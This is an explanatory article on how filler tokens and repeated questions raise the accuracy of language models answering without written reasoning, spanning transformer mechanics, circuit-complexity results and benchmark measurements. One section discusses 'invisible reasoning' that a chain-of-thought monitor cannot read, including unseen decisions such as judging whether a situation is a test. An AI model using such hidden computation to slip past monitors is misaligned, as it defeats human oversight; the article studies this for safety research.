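# Filler tokens and repeated questions: how extra text raises the accuracy of language models that answer without written reasoning

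## Answering at once, with and without extra tokens

Large language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word, a number or a punctuation mark. Models usually do better on questions that take several steps if they first write out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. In the answer-only setting, researchers require the model to answer at once, without written reasoning, and accuracy falls. Some models recover part of this loss when text without reasoning separates the question from the answer. This text may consist of filler tokens, which are the same sequence for every question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. It may also be the question itself, stated several times over, which is called problem repetition.

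### One problem, four prompts

For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt assembled 907 mostly easy competition problems. In one, the solver must count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, the next has three, and the last two are left with each other, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, estimated that a strong high school contestant would need three to four minutes to solve it.

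A model can meet this problem in four ways:

- With a chain of thought, the model reasons in writing before it answers. It can put down 7 × 5 = 35 and then 35 × 3 = 105, reading its own intermediate results as it goes.
- In the answer-only format, the prompt consists of an instruction to reply with the number alone, without words or reasoning, and then the problem.
- In the filler format, the instruction also announces filler tokens "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". The problem follows, and after it a line that counts "1 2 3" and so on up to 300.
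- In the repetition format, the plain answer-only instruction comes first and then the problem five times, the later copies under labels such as "Problem (repeat 2)". The number of statements is r, so here r = 5.

Opus 4.5 answered the octopus problem correctly when the question was repeated. Across the whole problem set, it solved 90.6% with a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens and 45% when it had to answer without written reasoning. Adding filler tokens or repeating the question each raised that 45% to 51%.

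Two techniques keep a model to the answer-only format. The first is few-shot prompting. Greenblatt placed ten solved problems before the real one, each as a user message followed by a reply in the right format, to show the model how to reply. The second is prefilling, which Anthropic describes in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. The experimenter writes the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continues it. If the reply already begins with "Answer:", the model will probably continue with a number rather than a sentence of working. For models that do not accept a prefilled reply, Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message.

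Outside researchers can no longer set this up on some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 does not accept prefilling, and users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Outside researchers who want answer-only results must use older Claude models, other companies' models that still allow it, or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

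The filler prompt differs from the plain one by both announcing the filler and containing it. A reader of Greenblatt's post suspected that the announcement might cause the gain, perhaps because the model takes it as a sign that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. Accuracy was 45.2% with the plain prompt and 45.8% when the prompt announced filler but contained none. It was 50.4% with filler but no announcement, and 51.1% when the prompt described the filler numbers as "distractor tokens". For this model, at least, the gain depends on the tokens being present and hardly at all on what the prompt says about them.

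### What the network computes at a meaningless token

Counting to 300 can help a model solve a problem about pairing tentacles because of how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that many later researchers have adopted.

The network starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 96 of them. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result back to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. In a large model it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, most of which can hold information other than the token's identity. After the last layer, the network converts the vector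 at the last position into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Most of a layer's work treats each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another. At every position *j*, an attention head (one of many small units that work in parallel within a layer) computes two vectors from the residual stream: a key, which helps to determine who reads from this position, and a value, which is what they get. The reading position *i* computes a query. The match between query *i* and key *j* sets a weight $A_{ij}$, and the head then collects

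$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$

where $v_j$ is the value at position *j*. A projection of $r_i$ goes into the residual stream at position *i*. The condition *j* ≤ *i* makes attention one-way, or causal: a position can read from itself and from what stands before it, and never from what comes after. Later text therefore cannot change the keys and values of earlier positions, so the software computes them once and stores them. This store is the KV cache.

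In the octopus prompt with filler, the residual stream at the number 217 starts out as the vector for "217", which holds nothing about tentacles. In every layer, this position can read from the words of the problem, and the network applies the same weights there as at any other position. After some layers, the vector could hold a partial result such as 35. The network's prediction for the token after 217 is discarded, because the prompt already contains 218. But the keys and values remain in the cache, so when the network processes "Answer:", its attention heads can read from all the filler positions as well as from the problem. Without filler, the answer position can draw only on the problem, the text before the problem, and whatever the network computes at the answer position itself.

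The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel but don't add layers, which limits the kinds of problem they can help with. A chain of thought also adds sequential steps, because each token the model writes goes back through all the layers.

If this account is right, filler placed before the question should not help, because the model's computation at those positions cannot use text that comes later. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested this on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and found that filler improved accuracy only when it came between the question and the answer.

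They also tested directly whether the answer position uses information stored at the filler positions. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with questions that add the same number to a different fact. They ran the model on both questions, each followed by the same row of dots, and copied the cached keys and values at the dots from the first run into the second. The answer to the first question then rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and in some cases the model gave it as its answer. Since the dots were identical in both runs, the information must have come through the vectors at those positions.

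That shows one way filler can affect the answer in these models, but it does not show that every gain from filler arises this way. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) define filler tokens much as above, as a fixed sequence that carries no information about the particular problem. They note that such a sequence could still act as a cue about how to respond. It also shifts the positions of later tokens and changes how attention spreads over the prompt. They therefore do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone.

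### Computation that a monitor cannot read

Safety researchers are interested in this because one of the more practical ways to check on a model is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading its written reasoning for signs of deception or a harmful plan. Monitoring catches only the reasoning that the model puts into words. Baherwani and colleagues use the term "invisible reasoning" for computation that affects the outcome but leaves no interpretable trace in the output. Filler is an extreme case, because if the filler is the numbers from 1 to 300, a monitor reads the same numbers whatever the model has worked out.

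Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time in the answer-only setting. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figure was about three minutes. They judged that this might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for complex, long-term plans to gain power.

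Neither group claims that models now hide their reasoning in this way. Ward and colleagues measured what a model could plausibly do unseen, and Baherwani and colleagues say they have not shown that filler helps misbehaviour get past a monitor in a realistic setting. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from the residual stream at the filler positions, so people with access to the model's internals can inspect some of the computation, although a monitor who sees only text cannot.

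### The null results of 2023

The same concern motivated the first tests of filler on large models. If a chain of thought helps mainly by giving the network more positions to compute at, the written steps may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer, and a monitor would learn little from reading them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether filler tokens raise accuracy, using a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant. They used eight multiple-choice tests on subjects such as school science, algebra word problems, logic and common misconceptions. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, then replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, varying its length in steps of five tokens from zero to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any of the tests.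 It dropped slightly on some, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because such strings were rare in the model's training data.

On seven of the eight tests, a full chain of thought changed accuracy by less than five points, and on one of those seven it lowered accuracy. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the model scored 96% with or without it. The lack of benefit from dots on these seven tests is therefore not very informative. The exception was AQuA, the set of algebra problems, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and dots did not raise it at all.

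Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, followed up at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with more models and a different procedure. The model had to write the filler itself, for instance by counting to 10 or reciting the start of the alphabet, after three worked examples that did the same. One set of experiments used four kinds of mathematics problem:

- word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics
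- the next term of a quadratic sequence
- the greatest common divisor of two numbers
- sums of 10 to 15 small numbers

Sachan ran GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on some of these, and neither improved. Both also often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number when counting to 20. In another set of experiments, Sachan tested models of the GPT-3 family on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning problems. Sachan recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, hoping this would be a more sensitive measure than the share of correct answers, and again found no benefit.

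GPT-4 was the exception. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 percentage points with filler, a statistically significant difference, and a slightly different prompt gave similar results. Its accuracy on quadratic sequences did not improve, and the results for sums and common divisors were noisy. If filler provides extra room for parallel work, one would expect nearly the reverse, because a network could try many candidate divisors at once, whereas a word problem usually requires one step after another.

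Nobody has established why the extra text helped GPT-4 on GSM8K. A commenter on Sachan's post suggested that the strange text might have interrupted bad habits GPT-4 learned from training on human feedback, or sent the problem to a more capable part of the network. Sachan thought both explanations were probably wrong, and objected to the first because GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had similar training but didn't show the effect. When Greenblatt tested GPT-4 on the competition problems two years later, it solved 16.6% without filler and 16.9% with a count to 300, so the gain on GSM8K did not carry over.

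The same commenter argued that filler should never help, because a sequence fixed in advance cannot tell the model anything about the task or store any work in progress. This is true of the text, but the vectors at those positions depend on the question, as others in the discussion pointed out and the cache transplants later confirmed. The models of 2023 also had these extra positions available for computation but, with the possible exception of GPT-4, made no measurable use of them. Greenblatt found gains in many later models, the earliest being Claude Opus 3, from 2024.

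## What extra token positions can compute at fixed depth

Filler tokens add positions but no layers, so they can help with a task that splits into many independent pieces, but mostly not with a long chain of dependent steps.

### Why filler adds width but not depth

Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position *i* after layer *l*. The network computes it from the vectors that the layer below produced at the same position and at earlier ones:

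$h_i^{(l)} = f_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$

No position, early or late, can use a result from layer 2 before layer 3.

If each layer can do one step, a four-layer network without filler can complete only four steps of a five-step problem in which each step needs the result of the one before. Putting 100 dots between the question and the answer adds 400 layer computations (100 positions times 4 layers), but none of them can do the fifth step. A dot can do step 1 in layer 1, but later positions can't read the result until layer 2, and by then the answer position could have done step 1 itself. Passing a result to a later position always means moving up a layer, so any path through the dots still contains at most four steps.

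In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan drew a model's computation as a grid with one column per token. Adding columns does not lengthen the longest path through it. A later post, *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, compares adding filler to making each layer larger, and writing a chain of thought to adding layers.

A chain of thought avoids the limit because each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. Once the model has written "35" in the octopus problem, it can use all its layers to multiply 35 by 3. With *L* layers and *k* written tokens, the longest path can run through (*k* + 1)*L* layers. The experimenter chooses filler tokens in advance, so nothing the last layer computes at a filler position gets back to the first.

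Tokens that make no sense to a reader can still add depth if the model chooses them. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to write a short sequence of reserved new tokens in place of worded reasoning. The models performed about as well as with an ordinary chain of thought and used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. These tokens are as unreadable as filler dots, but each one depends on what the model has computed so far, so it can carry a result back to the first layer.

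A network can fail at a problem with far fewer steps than it has layers, because the layers must also do the steps in the right order. Readers of *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* discussed the example of asking when Barack Obama's wife was born. In a single forward pass, the network must identify her in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her date of birth. If training has put the two lookups in the opposite order, filler tokens don't help. With a chain of thought, the order doesn't matter, because the model can write her name and start again from the first layer.

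Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the argument precise. A layer is a loose unit, since it contains several operations, so they break the whole network down into operations on at most two numbers. They then count the longest chain of these operations between one readable token and the next, and call its length the opaque serial depth. On this measure, depth does grow a little with the number of tokens. Attention sums over all the positions it can read, and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds: one adds them in pairs, then adds the pair sums, and so on. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, their upper bound for *T* tokens is

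$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$

If filler lengthens a prompt from 100 tokens to 400, this bound rises by 40, or about 0.35%. Tasks that mainly need depth therefore stay about as hard as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general form of this problem.

The argument covers standard transformers but not some newer designs. In a recurrent layer, each position updates a state that it receives from the previous position, so a chain of computation can pass through many positions within one layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the bound on depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which would include filler. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar measure for open-weight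 models and found that depth has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. Kimi-K3, which uses a recurrent type of layer called Gated DeltaNet, is an exception, with significantly more depth per layer.

A looped transformer also gains depth, because it runs its vectors through the same block of layers several times. This gain doesn't come from filler. According to Sheffield and colleagues, some reporting suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be looped. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the model's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

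### 3SUM worked by hand

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tests whether a transformer can use extra token positions at all. This required a task with a lot of computation but few steps that depend on earlier ones, so the paper uses a version of 3SUM, a classic problem in computer science. Each input is a short row of digits, and the model must decide whether any three different inputs add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum (addition modulo 10).

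The four inputs in the example are A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. One method is to add each pair and then look for a third input that would complete the sum.

| Pair | Sum | Third input needed | Present? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

The answer is "True" because B + C + D gives 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first digit and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second, and both sums end in 0. The method finds this triple three times, once from each pair in it.

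The rows of the table don't depend on each other, so six dots can compute all six at the same time. In one layer, the dot for B and C attends to those two inputs and adds them, which leaves 83 in its vector. In the next layer, it attends to the inputs again to search for 27 and finds D. The answer position then attends to all the dots and outputs "True" if any of them found a match.

The number of steps stays the same as inputs are added, but the number of dots has to grow because *n* inputs form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 6 pairs for 4 inputs and 66 for 12. Since all dots are the same token, the network can use only a dot's position to match it to a pair. Pfau and colleagues supplied extra position information to make this easier.

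Without dots, the network has to do the same computation using only the input positions and the answer position. An attention head computes one weighted sum per position and layer, so each position can collect only a few pieces of information at a time. One-way attention adds a further limit, because the position of A cannot attend to B, C or D.

Pfau and colleagues expected 3SUM to become too hard for a transformer as the number of inputs grew, because attention relates positions in pairs and 3SUM is about triples. They call this argument heuristic. The theoretical limit they cite is so loose that a transformer with 10 million parameters might solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 inputs, so the evidence that filler helps on this task comes from their experiments.

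### What the small model learned

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million 3SUM problems. Half of the training sequences had dots between the problem and the answer. The other half had a written chain of thought there that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, much like the table above. For comparison, they trained the same network to answer immediately, with five times as many training steps.

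With 6 inputs of three digits each, the models with and without filler both learned the task. The gap between them widened as the number of inputs grew. At 12 inputs, the model with filler was right every time, while the model without it was right 66% of the time, which was close to chance. Lengthening the inputs also produced a gap, even with only 8 inputs, once each had six digits.

They also tested whether the model used the dots to compute its answer. They froze the trained model except for its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The model originally had 184 dots for 14 inputs, about twice the number of input pairs. Accuracy rose with each increase in dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On a version of the task easy enough to solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

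In their other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs of inputs that add up to zero, which a transformer can do in a single forward pass. But Pfau and colleagues disguised the inputs by shifting every digit, and only the last token of the question shows which of ten sets of shifts they used. Because attention is one-way, the network cannot undo the shifts at the input positions, which come before that token.

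The "filler" here was the disguised input repeated, with dots in between, so it was a form of problem repetition. The network can read both the key and the inputs at these later positions. In the best of five runs, the model scored 94% with this filler, 95% with a chain of thought and 79% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

The result on 3SUM depended on the kind of chain of thought in the training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained on sequences with dots and no chains of thought, accuracy on problems with 14 inputs stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler. A chain of thought that lists pair sums gives the network a correct target at each position, and no sum depends on another, so the network can carry out the same additions when dots replace the sums. Pfau and colleagues call such a chain parallelizable.

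They also tried "instance-adaptive" chains of thought, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For the inputs A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, such a chain considers only the triples whose first digits add up to zero modulo 10, which are ABC and BCD. It then checks their second digits. ABC fails because 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, and BCD passes because 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. But the model processes all the dots in parallel, so the computation at one dot can't start from the finished result at another.

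Models trained on these chains did no better with dots than without them in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, accuracy exceeded 95%, but the model still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

Most worked solutions that people write are instance-adaptive, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. The null results of 2023 are consistent with this. Pfau and colleagues expected the ability to emerge if ordinary text turned out to contain enough problems that split into parallel parts, along with worked solutions that split the same way. Greenblatt's later measurements show that the ability did emerge in large models, but not whether such text was the reason.

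### Filler and the class TC⁰

Complexity theory gives a more general account of what filler can add. Theorists compare a transformer to a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that turns a row of bits into a yes or a no. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates can be AND, OR and NOT gates, and threshold gates, which test whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of steps. Theorists believe that some familiar problems lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

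Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it has to answer at once. For an input of *n* tokens, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do everything the transformer does. Pfau and colleagues explain why filler does not change this. If one adds *n*² filler tokens, the circuit must handle *n* + *n*² tokens, but its size is still polynomial in *n* and its depth is still constant. The same holds for any other fixed power of *n*. A long enough chain of thought does take a transformer beyond TC⁰.

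Filler may still enlarge the set of problems that a transformer can solve within TC⁰. In logic, 3SUM is the question of whether there is an *i*, a *j* and a *k* such that inputs *i*, *j* and *k* add up to zero. This takes three nested quantifiers, which are phrases such as "there is" or "for every". With *n* inputs and *m* variables, there are *n*ᵐ ways to assign inputs to variables, and *n*ᵐ filler tokens can hold one assignment each.

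*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how the layers then evaluate such a formula from the inside out. With four inputs and three variables, there are 4³ = 64 filler tokens, one for each assignment. The token for (B, C, D) looks up its three inputs and records that they sum to zero. To check whether any third input sums to zero with B and C, it attends to the four tokens whose assignments begin with B and C and averages their results. One of the four recorded a match, so the average is 1/4, which is above the cut-off of 1/(2*n*) = 1/8, and the answer is yes. Another layer does the same for *j*, and another for *i*.

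Each additional variable multiplies the number of tokens by *n*, and each additional level of nesting requires one more layer. The pair method for 3SUM uses fewer tokens because a dot can search for the third input without a separate token for every candidate.

### What the theorems prove

With this construction, Merrill and Sabharwal settled a question that Pfau and colleagues had left open. Transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ when given polynomially many filler tokens. Fixed depth means that the number of layers does not grow with the length of the input, though a harder problem may need more layers.

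The theorem is about an idealised transformer whose attention heads read only the best-matching positions, averaging them if several tie. Each layer can select parts of the residual stream before normalising them. Numbers are stored with order log *n* bits of precision, which grows slowly with the input length *n*. The theorem also uses a uniform version of TC⁰, in which one simple rule must generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without such a rule, one could build the answers into the circuits by hand.

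Merrill and Sabharwal add loops to go beyond TC⁰. A network with filler that repeats a block of layers about log *n* times can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph.

This leaves open whether the filler is necessary, since a transformer might be able to solve all of TC⁰ without it. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, examined this. Their pause tokens are blank tokens after the input, like filler, and what they could prove depends on the precision of the numbers inside the network:

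- At constant precision, every number has the same few bits however long the input is. With polynomially many pause tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰ that has no threshold gates. Without pause tokens it can solve strictly fewer. For a given kind of transformer without them, some fixed power of *n* limits the size of the circuit that simulates it, and AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits.
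- At logarithmic precision, the transformer with pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. London and Kanade could not prove that it can solve fewer without them. Such a proof would need strong lower limits on the size of threshold circuits, and finding these is a long-standing open problem.

The "strictly" in London and Kanade's title therefore applies to constant precision. Even at that precision, the unqualified result allows an unrelated network for every input length. When one efficient procedure must generate all the networks, they prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers, and only with a number of pause tokens that grows faster than any polynomial.

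They also prove that, at constant precision, pause tokens cannot replace layers. For a transformer with any fixed number of layers, some deeper transformer can solve problems that the shallower one cannot solve with any polynomial number of pause tokens.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) brought these results together in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. They show that neither the network's width nor the choice between ordinary softmax attention and the idealised kind affects what a padded transformer can compute, provided that each position has enough bits to tell the positions apart. Constant precision gives AC⁰ and growing precision gives TC⁰. They conjecture that transformers of realistic size are weaker without filler in both cases, but they have no proof for uniform networks. The known constructions also don't show how little filler a particular problem needs.

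### Expressible is not the same as learned

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. In their proofs, London and Kanade write the circuit's wiring into the vectors that mark each token's position, then choose weights that follow it. Training might never produce such weights, and there is no reason to expect a language model trained on ordinary text to contain the wiring for the problem in its prompt.

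London and Kanade ran into this difficulty when they trained a two-layer transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. When training gave feedback only on the final answer, the model never did better than chance at any length, with or without pause tokens. It learned to use pause tokens only when training also gave the correct value at each one. These values indicated whether the row contained at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on.

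With intermediate hints and one pause token per bit, the model outperformed both versions without pause tokens, which had also received hints. Of those two, the version with one-way attention fell to chance by a length of 100 bits, while the version in which every position could read every other stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Since the model with pause tokens outperformed even the second version, the tokens must have provided more than access to the whole input. London and Kanade suggest that they served as workspace.

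The theorems also involve far more filler than experiments on large models do. For a question of 100 tokens, *n*² is 10,000 and *n*³ is a million, while Greenblatt's filler was a count to 300. A class such as TC⁰ also describes how a problem behaves as inputs grow without limit, whereas a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum prompt length. A real model may solve short instances of a problem outside TC⁰ and fail on problems well inside it.

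### Why filler can help on problems that look serial

A problem that people solve one step after another does not necessarily require a deep computation, so filler could still help with Greenblatt's competition problems, which people solve that way. To find the parity of a row of bits, a person would go along the row and keep track of "odd" or "even", which takes one step per bit. The threshold method takes two steps in total. For the row 1011, one round of gates tests in parallel whether there are at least one, two, three and four ones, and gets 1, 1, 1, 0. The next gate computes 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd.

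Chains of lookups can shrink in a similar way. Suppose each item in a list points to another, and the question is where you land after eight jumps. Every position can compute where two jumps lead in the first round, where four lead in the second, and where eight lead in the third. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* relates *k* such jumps to a depth of order log *k*.

If a later step depends on an earlier result, a network can also compute the later step for every possible result in advance. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* describes this as doing all the branches in parallel and then discarding most of them. For example, if the first step yields a single digit, ten positions could carry out the second step, one for each digit, while the network is still working on the first. This is wasteful, but the filler positions would otherwise be unused.

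Even when a problem's steps cannot be reduced in number, extra token positions may let the model complete a single step in fewer layers. One reader of that post argued that a model might be unable to do a certain step within three layers without filler, but able to do it by spreading the work over many filler positions. The layers it saves are then free for later steps. On this view, filler is useless only if the shortest possible chain of steps is too long to fit in the network's layers, and some leading models have more than 100 layers.

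Sachan also speculated that a model that adds unreliably could repeat a sum at several positions and average out the errors. Filler would then raise accuracy without making any new problem solvable.

A gain from filler on multi-step problems is therefore compatible with the depth limit and is not evidence that the model carried out a longer chain of reasoning. Even the octopus problem can be done partly in parallel. One position can compute 7 × 5 while another computes 3 × 1, so the product takes two rounds of multiplication instead of three.

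## Gains on mathematics problems from counting filler and repeated problems

In December 2025, Greenblatt measured how much filler and repetition help on two sets of mathematics problems. Unlike 3SUM, these problems were not selected for splitting into parallel parts. Greenblatt considers mathematics especially serial compared with other kinds of reasoning, which makes it a hard test for tokens that add parallel computation without adding sequential steps.

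### Two sets of problems

The first set consists of 3,000 arithmetic expressions that a program generated at random. Each has five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One of them, with // meaning "divide and round down", is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The innermost operation is −35 × 23 = −805. Then −805 // 30 = −27, −27 × −68 = 1,836, and −65 − 1,836 = −1,901. The first bracket gives 133, so the answer is 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the previous result, and only the first bracket can be worked out separately.

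The second set contains the 907 competition problems, including the one about the octopus. Greenblatt compiled this set because Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised the problems usually used for testing. The model scored 80% to 90% without written reasoning on past papers of two American high school contests and on a standard collection called MATH. It also solved the hard problems about as often as the easy ones, which would be strange if it were working out the answers.

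About 600 of the 907 problems come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and many of them need only basic algebra followed by some arithmetic. About 250 come from Hungarian high school competitions, and about 40 from a recent Harvard–MIT tournament. Opus 4.5 extracted the problems and answers from PDF files with little checking, and Greenblatt thinks more than 2% of the recorded answers may be wrong. These errors lower the scores in every format, so they should not favour any one format.

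The ten solved examples in each prompt came from the same set as the real problem. Counting to 300 takes somewhat more than 300 tokens, because the line has a label and some models use separate tokens for the spaces.

### The gains for Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5 improved on both sets, and by about twice as much on arithmetic.

| Format | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question once, no filler | 45.2% | 46.2% |
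| Question twice | 49.2% | 55.1% |
| Question five times | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| Question ten times | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| Question once, count to 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Question once, count to 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |

The two filler results for arithmetic have a slightly different baseline of 46.8%. Greenblatt ran some of the arithmetic experiments, apparently including the filler ones, on only 600 of the 3,000 expressions.

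The six-point gain on 907 problems is very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect, is about 6 in 10 million for stating the problem five times and 4 in 10 million for filler. These values are so low because Greenblatt used paired t-tests, which measure how the result on each problem changes from one format to the other.

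Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 problems in the plain format and 51 with filler. If each format were tested on a different set of 100 problems, the gap would be weak evidence that filler helps, because one set might happen to be easier for the model. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven points.

Now suppose both formats are tested on the same 100 problems. With filler, 7 answers change from wrong to right, 1 changes from right to wrong, and the other 92 stay as they were, so they don't favour either format. If filler had no effect, each of the 8 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would come up about 7% of the time. With 900 problems and the same proportions, the split would be 63 to 9, and one at least that uneven would come up less than once in a billion tries.

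When the problem was stated five times, Greenblatt's totals and p-value imply that roughly 118 of the 907 results changed, about 86 from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. A test that ignored the pairing would have given a p-value of about 0.01.

The net gain can be much smaller than the number of answers that change. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to recall two numbers, such as atomic numbers, and add them. Counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right, but enough others changed from right to wrong that accuracy rose by only about three points.

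### How the gain changes with length

The first repeat brings most of the gain. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5's accuracy rises by 8.9 points when the question appears twice, and the next eight repeats together add 5.3. Accuracy then stays level, at 59.9% with both five and forty statements of the question.

Accuracy follows a similar curve as the filler gets longer. A count to 30 raises arithmetic accuracy from 46.8% to 56.5%, and a count to 100 gives the best result, 58.7%. With a count to 1,000, accuracy falls to 55.5%, still well above the baseline. On competition problems, accuracy peaks at a longer count, reaching 51.5% with a count to 1,000. It is 50.2% with a count to 3,000, but a difference that small may be noise.

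Other models lose more from very long filler. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on competition problems rises from 37.0% to 44.0% with a count to 300, but only to 40.6% with a count to 3,000. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which hardly gains from filler at any length, drops from 15.8% to 11.0% on arithmetic with a count to 1,000.

Greenblatt did not investigate why long filler lowers accuracy. In principle, a network could ignore the positions it doesn't need, so the decline probably has to do with how these models learned to handle long, monotonous text.

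### Which models gain

Greenblatt tried the full range of lengths on GPT-4.1 and six of Anthropic's models. The other models got only one amount of repetition and one amount of filler per problem set, the ones that had looked best for Anthropic's models. For competition problems, the problem was stated five times or the filler counted to 300. For arithmetic, the problem was stated ten times or the filler counted to 100. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models.

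| Model | Competition, repetition | Competition, filler | Arithmetic, repetition | Arithmetic, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +6.0 | +5.8 | +13.0 | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +5.3 | +7.0 | +10.7 | +8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +7.5 | +6.7 | +17.1 | +13.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +6.6 | +7.2 | +15.1 | −21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +4.0 | +2.1 | +8.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
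| DeepSeek V3 | +1.6 | +2.2 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Differences of about one percentage point mean little here, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on competition problems in the plain format was 47.1% in one run and 46.1% in another.

Filler and repeating the question help the strongest Claude models about equally. For weaker models, repetition is more reliable. The accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rises from 31.6% to 35.8% on competition problems when the question appears five times, while its gain from filler is too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.2 gains 8.3 points on arithmetic from repetition but shows no clear gain from filler.

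On competition problems, repetition produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested both ways, and filler did so in 8. A few of these gains are borderline, such as GPT-5.2's from filler, which has a p-value of 0.049. With so many comparisons, one or two p-values are likely to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

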